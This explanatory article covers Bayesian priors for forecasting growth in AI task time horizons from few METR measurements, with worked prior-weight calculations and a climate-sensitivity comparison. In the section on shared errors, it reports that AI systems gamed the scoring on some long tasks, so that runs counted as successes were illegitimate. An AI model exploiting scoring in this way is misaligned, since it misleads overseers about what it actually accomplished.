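# Priors on AI growth rates: where they come from and how far they decide forecasts made from few data

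## What is a prior on an AI growth rate?

A prior on an AI growth rate is a probability distribution over how fast some measure of AI capability grows, which a forecaster chooses before using the measurements. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning from data as revising earlier probabilities. Most forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability extend a trend through past measurements. With plenty of measurements, forecasters with quite different priors make nearly the same forecast. But AI trends are often based on only a handful of models, and then the prior can shift the forecast by many months.

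METR, a research non-profit, measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) published time horizons for five models released in 2025, three of them Anthropic's Claude models and two from OpenAI.

| Model | Release date | Time horizon (minutes) | METR's interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
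| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

When will the horizon reach one working month? *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, counts a working month as 167 hours.

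### A line through five points

The usual way to extend such a series is to assume steady exponential growth, which becomes a straight line once the horizons are in logarithms:

log2(horizon) = a + b × time + error

A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so going from 60 to 120 minutes raises it by one, from 5.9 to 6.9. The constant a sets the height of the line, and the error is each model's distance from it. The slope b is the growth rate in doublings per year. The doubling time in years is 1/b, so two doublings a year means a doubling time of six months, and four a year means three months.

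Ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, puts b at about 3.1 for the five models, a doubling time of 118 days. The milestone date then follows from one division:

years to go = doublings still needed ÷ b

A working month is 10,020 minutes, 31 times the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, and that is 4.97 doublings. At 3.1 a year they take 1.6 years from November 2025, so the horizon reaches 167 hours in July 2027. (The fitted line stands a little above Opus 4.5's own point. Starting from the line brings the date forward by about two weeks.)

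METR fitted the same kind of line to longer stretches of its data. With the same starting point of 320 minutes in November 2025, its doubling times lead to quite different dates:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time (days) | Growth rate b | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196.5 | 1.9 | July 2028 |
| 2023 onward | 130.8 | 2.8 | September 2027 |
| 2024 onward | 88.6 | 4.1 | February 2027 |
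| The five models of 2025 | 118 | 3.1 | July 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are nearly eighteen months apart, and the rows differ only in which past models count as evidence about the future. A forecaster who picks a row has already made a judgement about growth rates, and a prior is a way to write such a judgement down.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose b can only be 2, 3 or 4 doublings a year. Before looking at the five models, a forecaster who remembers the slower years gives these rates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, which form the prior.

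The likelihood is how probable the observed horizons are under each candidate rate. To calculate it, we can assume that models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, roughly as these five do, and fit the line's height separately for each slope. The five horizons are then about ten times as probable under a slope of 3 as under a slope of 2, and between four and five times as probable as under a slope of 4.

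Bayes' rule joins the two. For each rate, multiply the prior probability by the likelihood, then rescale the products so that they add up to 100%. The result is the posterior. A second forecaster, who starts with equal probabilities for the three rates, does the same multiplication and gets different numbers:

| Growth rate b | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Relative likelihood | Posterior from a 60/30/10 prior | Posterior from an equal prior |
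|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | May 2028 | 0.10 | 16% | 8% |
| 3 | July 2027 | 1.00 | 78% | 76% |
| 4 | February 2027 | 0.22 | 6% | 16% |

Both forecasters now think 3 is the most probable rate, so the data had a large effect. But their probabilities for the slow and fast cases still differ by a factor of two or more, and those are the cases a planner would most want to know about. In practice, b can take any value and a smooth curve replaces the three probabilities, but the multiplication is the same.

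### What a time horizon measures

The likelihood can be no more accurate than the horizons used to compute it. METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version used for the January table has 228 tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe one that takes a person three seconds (pick out the file that is a shell script) and one that takes eight hours (speed up a trading backtest with custom graphics-processor code). METR hires skilled professionals, times them on the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

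The AI system then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is how steeply the probability falls, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this estimation doesn't use release dates. METR uses them only to plot the horizons against time, so the straightness of the line is an empirical finding rather than an assumption of the method.

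The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, not the time the system works on its own, and the horizon does not cover all two-hour jobs. The July 2027 date applies to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, scored automatically and timed using people without prior context. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work to estimate the length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and he reckons that extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are uncertain, because his benchmark figure is an extrapolation and his OpenAI figure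 includes his own adjustment. But a 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take another 1.6 years at the five-model rate if both horizons grew equally fast, and longer if the real-world horizon grows more slowly, as Naam argues.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The five models of 2025 are all above the 2-to-30-minute range, so growth rates from longer series, which include that range, may not apply to them.

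Errors in the human times have a limited effect on the forecast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which at 3.1 doublings a year shifts the milestone by nearly five months. An error in b matters more for more distant milestones, because it affects every doubling still to come.

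### Why there are so few data

Only a few models a year push the frontier forward, and METR does not measure all of them. In January it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, 11 of them state of the art when they appeared. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a time horizon.

Older models would help if they belonged to the same trend, but they may not. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, and that the slower pace will probably return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The trend may also have changed more recently. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports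 METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That index doesn't measure time horizons, but if horizons sped up at the same moment, four of the five models above belong to the earlier, slower trend.

The suite also has few long tasks. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for the January table. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, METR timed people on just 5 of those, and no task is longer than 30 hours. The 167-hour milestone is more than five times as long as the longest task.

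Near that ceiling, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures are somewhat high. With only five data points, changing one can move the forecast by months. If the whole 20% fell on Claude Opus 4.5 and the other four models were unchanged, the growth rate would drop from 3.1 to 2.7 and the milestone would slip from July to November 2027.

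METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. The models did worse on work that needs judgement. For example, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them useful. Longer tasks allow METR to measure longer horizons, but changing the suite can also change earlier estimates. When METR last changed its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The 16-hour warning applies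 to the older suite, which also produced the five horizons in the example, all well below 16 hours.

### How much a prior asserts

A flat prior gives every growth rate in some range the same probability, so the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood within that range. A flat prior is still an assumption about growth, because a prior that is flat in one unit may not be flat in another. If probability is spread evenly over growth rates from 1 to 5 doublings a year, the chance of growth slower than 1.67 doublings a year is one in six. That chance rises to one in two if probability is instead spread evenly over the same range expressed as doubling times, 2.4 to 12 months.

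A weakly informative prior makes absurd growth rates, such as a doubling every week, improbable and otherwise has little effect on the estimate. An informative prior is narrow enough to move the posterior noticeably. Whether a prior counts as informative therefore depends on the data. The same prior can dominate an estimate based on five models but have little effect on one based on fifty.

One real example of an informative prior comes from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the 2019–2025 pace would lead to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Starting from Claude Opus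 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, her forecast implies a median growth rate of about 2.0 doublings a year, with a range from 1.4 to 2.6. It can serve as a prior for the models of 2026, but it already takes the models of 2025 into account, so using it as a prior for the five models above would count the same evidence twice.

Within weeks, METR added the first new data point, estimating Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. That was more than a doubling in two and a half months, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. She may well be right, but the interval on the estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would mean no improvement over Opus 4.5. How much one such measurement should change a forecast depends on how confident the forecaster was in her prior.

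### Growth rates and arrival dates

Some forecasters put a prior directly on the arrival date instead of on the growth rate. Suppose someone thinks the horizon is equally likely to reach 167 hours on any day from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036. Under the milestone formula, this prior puts half its probability on growth rates below about 0.8 doublings a year, slower than any rate METR has fitted. The forecaster may expect the trend to break rather than expect slow growth. A prior on the date combines those beliefs, so it is unclear how to update it on a new measurement of b. A forecaster who uses a prior on the growth rate has to state separately any doubts about whether the trend will last.

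The prior on the growth rate b and the distribution of milestone dates it implies also differ in shape, because the formula for the date divides by b. Starting from 3 doublings a year, one more doubling a year makes the milestone five months earlier, and one fewer makes it ten months later. Symmetrical uncertainty about b therefore gives a long tail of late dates.

A forecast of "July 2027" can come almost entirely from five measurements, or from a firm earlier opinion that those measurements barely changed, and the date alone doesn't show which. For a straight-line trend, the prior weight measures how much the forecaster's earlier opinion contributes. It is the share of the posterior mean growth rate that comes from the prior's centre rather than from the data.

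## How much does the prior count when there are only a few data points?

The prior's weight depends on how confident the forecaster was in a growth rate before seeing the data, compared with how precisely the data determine that rate. Data from only five models determine it poorly. Two forecasters who start with the same best guess and see the same five time horizons can still differ by eight months on when AI will reach a time horizon of one working month, only because one was more confident in the guess.

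### The weighting formula

Suppose the prior on the growth rate b is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with centre m0 and standard deviation s0. The data supply a fitted slope b̂ with a standard error se, which measures how far the fitted slope would typically land from the true one. For a straight line with independent errors,

se = σ ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' scatter around the line, t is each model's release date in years and t̄ is the average release date. More scatter makes the slope less certain, and release dates that are further apart make it more certain. For the moment, assume that we know σ.

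As functions of b, the prior and the likelihood then have the same shape:

prior ∝ exp(−(b − m0)² ÷ 2s0²)

likelihood ∝ exp(−(b − b̂)² ÷ 2se²)

(The likelihood takes this form if the line's height has a flat prior.) Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which adds the exponents. The sum of two quadratics in b is another quadratic, so the posterior is also a normal distribution, and completing the square gives its centre:

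posterior mean = w × m0 + (1 − w) × b̂

w = se² ÷ (se² + s0²)

This w is the prior weight. Precision is one divided by the variance, and the formula weights each source by its precision. The posterior's precision is the sum of the two, 1/s0² + 1/se².

If the estimate's standard error, se, equals the prior's standard deviation, s0, the prior and the data count equally. Because the formula squares both, a standard error three times as large as s0 gives the prior 90% of the weight. The prior's weight, w, doesn't depend on the distance between the prior mean, m0, and the estimate, b̂, so a normal prior keeps the same weight even when the two are far apart.

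### Five models, two priors

The table shows the values used to calculate the slope for the five models of 2025. The release dates come from the research institute Epoch AI, and the horizons come from METR's January table, before its March correction. The average release date is 19 June 2025.

| Model | Days from average date | log2(horizon in minutes) | Distance from fitted line (doublings) | Share of Σ(t − t̄)² |
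|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −115 | 5.91 | −0.23 | 29% |
| o3 | −64 | 6.92 | +0.35 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | −28 | 6.66 | −0.21 | 2% |
| GPT-5 | +49 | 7.74 | +0.22 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +158 | 8.32 | −0.13 | 55% |

The fitted slope is 3.10 doublings a year. The squared distances from the line add up to 0.284. Dividing by 3, because fitting the line uses up two of the five data points, gives 0.095, and the square root is σ = 0.31 doublings. The squared time differences add up to 0.341, and the square root is 0.584 years. The slope's standard error is therefore se = 0.31 ÷ 0.584 = 0.53 doublings a year.

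A forecaster could centre the prior on 1.76 doublings a year, which matches the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. A confident forecaster might set the prior's standard deviation, s0, at 0.25, which puts 95% of the probability between 1.3 and 2.3 doublings a year, or doubling times between about 162 and 287 days. A less confident one might set s0 at 1, which widens the 95% range to between about zero and 3.7 doublings a year.

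- With s0 = 0.25, w = 0.278 ÷ (0.278 + 0.0625) = 0.82, and the posterior mean is 0.817 × 1.764 + 0.183 × 3.098 = 2.01.
- With s0 = 1, w = 0.278 ÷ (0.278 + 1) = 0.22, and the posterior mean is 0.218 × 1.764 + 0.782 × 3.098 = 2.81.

The tight prior leaves the forecast close to where it started. The wide prior lets the five models decide most of it.

The last column of the first table shows how much this depends on single models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 supply 84% of the information about the slope because they are at the two ends of the date range. The date chosen for o3 can also matter. Epoch AI lists its release date as 16 April 2025 and its publication date as 20 December 2024. April is the better choice, since OpenAI released the model then, but with the December date the slope would drop from 3.10 to 2.09 and its standard error would rise to 0.87. The tight prior would then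 have 92% of the weight.

### From growth rates to dates

A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 4.97 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025. A horizon of 125 working years, about what a team of 25 puts in over five years, is 250,500 hours, or 15.5 doublings from Opus 4.5's.

| Prior centred on 1.76 | Prior weight | Posterior mean growth rate | One working month | 125 working years |
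|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (data only) | 0% | 3.10 | July 2027 | November 2030 |
| s0 = 1 | 22% | 2.81 | September 2027 | June 2031 |
| s0 = 0.5 | 53% | 2.40 | December 2027 | May 2032 |
| s0 = 0.25 | 82% | 2.01 | May 2028 | August 2033 |
| Prior only | 100% | 1.76 | September 2028 | September 2034 |

Switching from the flat prior to the tight one moves the forecast date by 0.9 years for tasks that take a working month and by 2.7 years for tasks that take 125 working years. The gap is 64 days for each doubling still to come, so a prior that makes a tolerable difference to next year's forecast can determine a forecast for the 2030s.

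If we consider only the uncertainty in b, the two priors also give 80% ranges that don't overlap, although both forecasts use the same five measurements. The range for when the horizon reaches a working month is March to December 2027 with the flat prior and January to October 2028 with the tight prior.

### How many data is a prior worth?

A standard deviation of 0.25 doublings a year is hard to judge as large or small. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they use earlier evidence in a clinical trial, and one solution is to express the prior as an amount of data. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, defined this amount as follows:

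1. Start from an extremely vague prior with the same mean as the real one.
2. Update it with m hypothetical observations.
3. Compare how sharply the resulting posterior and the real prior are curved around the prior's mean, using the logarithm of each distribution.
4. The prior effective sample size is the m at which the two curvatures match best.

For a normal distribution, that curvature is the precision. If each observation measures an unknown average with variance σ², then m observations have a precision of m/σ². Setting this equal to the prior's precision of 1/s0² gives m = σ²/s0². Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* that in standard cases like this one, the posterior mean weights the prior in proportion to its effective sample size and the data in proportion to the real sample size.

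A slope needs a small change to this, because models contribute very different amounts of information depending on their release dates. It is simpler to count in whole data sets like the one we have:

equivalent data sets = se² ÷ s0²

The tight prior carries as much weight as 0.278 ÷ 0.0625 = 4.45 such data sets, which is 4.45 ÷ 5.45 = 82% of the combined weight of prior and data. The wide prior carries as much weight as 0.28 of a data set. Morita and colleagues suggest that for 10 observations, a prior with an effective sample size of 1 is reasonable, while one with an effective sample size of 20, twice the number of observations, dominates the data. By that standard, the tight prior clearly dominates the data from the five models.

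The prior's 4.45 data sets are equivalent to about 22 models, if all 22 came out over the same nine months and were spread like the original five. If models instead kept appearing at the 2025 pace, about eight of them over 16 months would carry the same information, because the later ones would be further from the average date. The same prior can therefore be worth 22 models or eight, depending on the period, so any such count has to come with its period.

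Translating a prior into an equivalent amount of data helps check the forecaster's judgment. Morita, Thall and Müller note in *Evaluating the Impact of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Biostatistics* (2010) that prior information is difficult to quantify in all but the most stylised models. Their 2008 paper includes a trial of two cancer drugs given together. The doctors' prior was worth 547 patients for one drug alone and 757 for the other, but only 0.01 patients for the interaction between them. That was appropriate, because doctors had a lot of experience with each drug and none with the combination. Morita and colleagues write that if the prior had come from earlier trials with about 100 patients each, the doctors should have revised their answers after seeing those numbers. Similarly, the forecaster who chose the tight prior can ask whether they really know as much about the growth rate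 of 2025 as four or five more sets of measurements from that year would tell them.

The number of data points a prior is worth depends on the data model as well as on the prior. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, a study of treatments for Crohn's disease, calculates how many patients an expert prior on the drug upadacitinib would be worth in a new trial. If the standard deviation of patients' outcomes is 3.5, the prior is worth 4.2 patients, which the paper rounds up to 5. If the standard deviation is 8, the same prior is worth 22 patients, because each patient's outcome then provides less information about the drug.

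If a prior has heavier tails than a normal distribution, its effective sample size (the number of observations it is worth) also depends on how it is calculated. Neuenschwander and colleagues compared several methods on normal data with a Student t prior, which looks like a normal distribution but gives more probability to extreme values. With three degrees of freedom, which makes the tails quite heavy, the same prior was worth 33, 67 or 133 observations, depending on the method. They prefer the method that gives 67 because it meets a basic requirement that the others don't: after N new observations, the expected effective sample size should be the prior's plus N. If the tight prior were a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.25, it would be worth 1.5, 3.0 or 5.9 data sets under the three methods. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II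 clinical trials*, a scoping review, therefore calls it essential to report which method was used.

### The noise is uncertain too

So far we have treated σ as known, but 0.31 is an estimate from the same five models. The standard 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 0.17 to 1.15 doublings. At the low end, the prior's weight would be 59% for the tight prior and 8% for the wide one. At the high end, it would be 98% and 79%. A reported prior weight of 82% is therefore fairly rough.

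METR also published horizons of 56, 94, 86, 138 and 289 minutes for these five models on its earlier task suite. The fitted slope is nearly the same, 2.99 instead of 3.10. But the points lie closer to the line, so the standard error is 0.34 instead of 0.53, and the tight prior's weight falls from 82% to 64%. With so few points, the scatter is partly luck, and points that fall close to a line by chance make the data look more informative than they are.

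A fuller Bayesian calculation treats σ as unknown too and averages over its possible values. With the usual vague prior on σ, flat in its logarithm, the likelihood for b becomes a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its heavier tails make growth rates far from 3.10 less implausible, so the prior can pull the estimate further. For the tight prior, the posterior mean falls from 2.01 to 1.89, as though the prior's weight had risen from 82% to 90%. For the wide prior, it falls from 2.81 to 2.69, as though the weight had risen from 22% to 31%. The simple formula understates the prior's influence in this example, and a forecaster with only five points should use the fuller calculation.

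### How quickly new models outweigh the prior

If models appear at equal intervals g and their errors are independent, the sum in the standard error has a simple form:

Σ(t − t̄)² = g² × n(n² − 1) ÷ 12

With more than a few models, the information about the slope is nearly proportional to n³, where n is the number of models. If models are released at a steady pace, n is proportional to the length of the period observed, so the information grows roughly with the cube of that length. Doubling the period doubles the number of models and also doubles their average distance from the middle date. Each model's contribution depends on the square of its distance, so the total information increases about eight times.

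The tight prior would therefore dominate only briefly. The five models came out 68 days apart on average. At that pace, three more would be out seven months after Opus 4.5, which would reduce the prior's weight to about one half.

One more model can reduce the prior's weight almost as much if it comes out late enough. A model released on 19 June 2025, the average release date in the data, would have added nothing to our knowledge of the slope. One released in November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5, would multiply the information about the slope by six and cut the tight prior's weight to 43%, if the trend stayed straight and the new horizon was measured as precisely as the others.

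We can try this with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, which has a horizon of about 12 hours. Adding it to the other five models raises the slope to 3.4 and lowers the standard error to 0.37. The tight prior's weight drops from 82% to 68%, and its posterior mean rises from 2.0 to 2.3. This is only a rough exercise, because the 12-hour figure comes from after METR's March correction and the other five figures come from before it. We also treat the Opus 4.6 estimate as no noisier than the others, although its interval is far wider.

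That interval suggests a practical problem. The newest models should narrow the slope estimate the most, but they are also closest to the suite's ceiling. If σ is larger there, the cube law overstates how much new data narrow the estimate.

### If shocks are permanent

The cube law also depends on errors being temporary. A model that lands above the line has to tell us nothing about whether the next one will. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare this kind of trend with a random walk with drift, in which every shock is permanent:

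y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, and μ is the drift, which corresponds to b. In AI, a permanent shock could be a new training method that raises the horizon of one model and every later model.

The estimate of the drift is the average change from one period to the next. When these changes are summed, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value minus the first. Models released in between help to estimate the size of the shocks but don't improve the estimate of the drift. With m observed changes and shocks of variance K², the variance of the estimated drift is K²/m, so information about the drift grows only in proportion to the length of time observed.

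Suppose that the tight prior starts with 82% of the weight in both cases, and that models keep arriving every 68 days:

| Models | Period covered | Prior weight, independent errors | Prior weight, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 months | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 20 months | 35% | 66% |
| 20 | 3.6 years | 6% | 48% |
| 40 | 7.3 years | 1% | 31% |

After 20 models, the prior hardly matters if the errors are independent, but under a random walk it still has nearly half the weight, and a forecaster would need to justify the prior for years.

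Using the same starting point for both cases understates how much the prior counts under the random walk. Fitting the random walk to the five real models gives a drift of 3.2 doublings a year with a standard error of about 1.8, more than three times that of the straight line. With that standard error, the tight prior would start with 98% of the weight, and even the wide prior would start with 76%.

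A pure random walk probably overstates how much the prior counts. The measured horizon fell from 121 minutes for o3 to 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4, and the random walk treats that drop as a lasting setback for AI. It is more likely that one model was somewhat weaker or that the measurements were off. The five points also alternate between below and above the fitted line, a pattern typical of temporary errors, but they are too few to rule out some lasting shocks. The shocks are probably a mixture of temporary and lasting ones, in which case the prior counts for more than the straight-line formula suggests and less than the random walk suggests.

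Permanent shocks also add uncertainty to the forecast itself. When K is known, Farmer and Lafond give the variance of the forecast error τ steps ahead as

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term of the variance comes from future shocks, which no prior on the growth rate can reduce. The second comes from not knowing the drift, and it is the larger term when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The five models span nine months, and the forecast for a working month extends 19 months ahead. At that distance, uncertainty about the drift, which a prior can change, accounts for about two thirds of the variance.

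### When models share their errors

METR tests all its models on the same tasks, so the errors in their estimated horizons are not independent. If the tasks of a given length happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues say the errors are highly correlated between models, so they are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon.

This is right for an error that all models share equally, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Such an error also explains why METR's intervals look too wide for the data. The interval for GPT-5, 117 to 480 minutes, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings, but the five models scatter around their line by only 0.3. Treating the published intervals as independent errors in the formula would give the prior too much weight.

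Errors that only neighbouring models share have the opposite effect. Three of the five models come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and each company builds on its previous models. A method that works unusually well on METR's tasks can therefore raise the horizons of several successive models. This makes the scatter look small, while the slope is less certain than the formula implies. Suppose that successive models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, falling by half with each further step. The usual calculation then gives a standard error of 0.53 for the five-model slope, about a third below the correct value of about 0.77. With the larger standard error, the tight prior's weight rises from 82% to 91% and the wide prior's from 22% to 37%.

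Some errors affect only the later models, which changes the slope of the trend line. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes a review of runs on tasks longer than eight hours. At least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate, because the AI had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Weak models rarely get credit on such long tasks, so this kind of error mostly raises the measured horizons of strong models and makes growth look faster than it is.

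Adding more models doesn't remove error that comes from the tasks. For the trend since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which it found by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts at them. In doublings per year, this is a standard error of about 0.29, not counting the models' scatter around the trend line. If that standard error stayed the same, the tight prior would keep at least 58% of the weight no matter how many models METR added over the same years. METR's change of task suite in January raised its estimate for this period by about 0.6 doublings a year, which is more than the standard error of the five-model slope. METR attributes the increase to new tasks with a slightly different mix of difficulty.

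## Can a prior enter a forecast unnoticed?

A forecaster can influence a forecast without stating a belief about AI growth. The choice of unit, a setting in curve-fitting software and a default assumption about noise can all act as priors. Some of these affect the likelihood, so the prior weight doesn't include their effect.

### Flat on which scale?

Suppose a forecaster wants to stay neutral and says only that the doubling time could be anything from 2 to 12 months. That is the same as 1 to 6 doublings a year. To get probabilities from this range, the forecaster has to spread them evenly over something, and the doubling time D, the growth rate b and the logarithm of either are all natural choices. Each choice gives a different prior. If the prior is flat in D, which is 12/b, the density of b is

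density of b ∝ |dD/db| ∝ 1/b²

This makes a rate near 2 doublings a year nine times as probable as a rate near 6. The table shows what each choice implies for the 167-hour horizon, first from the prior alone and then after adding the five 2025 models, with the noise σ treated as unknown.

| Probability spread evenly over | Median doubling time, prior only | Median date, prior only | Median date with five models | 95% chance of reaching it by |
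|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7.0 months | October 2028 | August 2027 | July 2029 |
| Logarithm of either | 4.9 months | December 2027 | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| Growth rate | 3.4 months | April 2027 | July 2027 | May 2028 |

Before the data are used, the median dates are 18 months apart. Data from five models reduce that gap to about two months, but the dates in the last column still differ by more than a year. Someone planning for slow progress therefore has to consider the choice of scale here, while someone who only needs a central estimate can mostly ignore it.

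The advantage of the logarithmic scale is that it gives the same prior whether we work in doubling times or growth rates. But it still makes doubling times of 2 to 4 months and 3 to 6 months equally probable, and someone had to choose the ends of the prior's range.

### The same dispute in climate science

Climate scientists have argued about this problem for two decades. Climate sensitivity, S, is the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It equals about 3.7 divided by a feedback parameter λ, which measures how much more heat the Earth loses for each degree of warming. So S is inversely proportional to λ, just as the doubling time is to the growth rate.

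*Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) showed that the choice of prior could explain much of the disagreement about how high S might be. It proposed the rule of using a flat prior on whatever quantity you want to estimate. In *Comment on Frame et al.*, Annan (2006) welcomed the demonstration but objected that the rule contradicts itself. Suppose we measure a positive quantity X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. A flat prior on X gives a 2.3% chance that X is above 3. A flat prior on X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ is above 3⁴, which is the same event.

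The five models lead to the same contradiction. The chance of a doubling time longer than six months is 5% with a flat prior on the growth rate and 17% with a flat prior on the doubling time.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Frame and colleagues wanted to know what someone who knew nothing about S beforehand could learn from a study. Annan replied that people who use these estimates want them to be based on everything we know. Annan also argued that a flat prior doesn't represent ignorance, since it makes a value between 10 and 20 ten times as probable as one between 2.5 and 3.5. I find the second point hard to answer, and it applies equally to doubling times.

 

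Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, later measured the effect by combining the same record of historical warming with three priors. A flat prior on S gave a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 6.3 °C, and a flat prior on λ gave 1.0 to 3.1 °C. A half-Cauchy prior, which is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, gave 1.1 to 5.0 °C. They like the half-Cauchy because its reciprocal is also a half-Cauchy, so both S and λ keep their long tails, but they don't claim that everyone should use it.

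Another proposed solution is the Jeffreys prior, which is calculated from how informative the observations would be at each possible value. For a straight line with known noise, it is flat in the growth rate. Annan and Hargreaves reject this approach because it gives zero probability to anything the observations provide no information about. In a 2014 correction to their paper, Frame and colleagues left that argument open. They had miscalculated a likelihood, and fixing it raised their upper bound on S under a flat prior from 11.6 to 14.5 °C. They still concluded that priors explained much of the disagreement.

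More evidence has since reduced the problem without removing it. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined knowledge of feedback processes with historical and ancient climate records in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C when they varied their assumptions. Even so, Marvel and Webb (2025) note in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has only "medium confidence" in the upper bound.

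### A penalty is a prior

Curve-fitting software often includes a penalty that discourages extreme values. Until March 2026, METR's did too, and the penalty acted on β, the slope of each model's success curve. METR explains that the software should have chosen the curve that made the results most probable, but instead it maximised

C × Σ w × (log-likelihood of the result on each task) − β²

with C set to 10. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate.

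To see why this is a prior, take the logarithm of Bayes' rule. The log posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log prior, and a normal prior on β with centre zero and variance v contributes −β²/2v. Dividing METR's expression by C doesn't change which β is best, and it turns the penalty into −β²/C. The two match when

v = C/2 = 5

So the penalised fit finds the peak of a posterior whose prior on β has a standard deviation of about 2.2.

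That seems too wide to matter. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. A normal prior with variance 5 is only 4% lower there than at zero. But METR gives the formula only up to proportionality, so the software may also have rescaled the weights. With 228 tasks in 79 families of at most 20, the weights add up to between 106 and 134. If the software first divided them by their total, the variance relative to the original weights would be about 0.04, and the standard deviation about 0.2. A slope of 0.6 would then be three standard deviations from the prior's centre. This reading fits the size of the effect better, though only the code could confirm it. (Some software also halves the penalty, which would double the variance in either case.)

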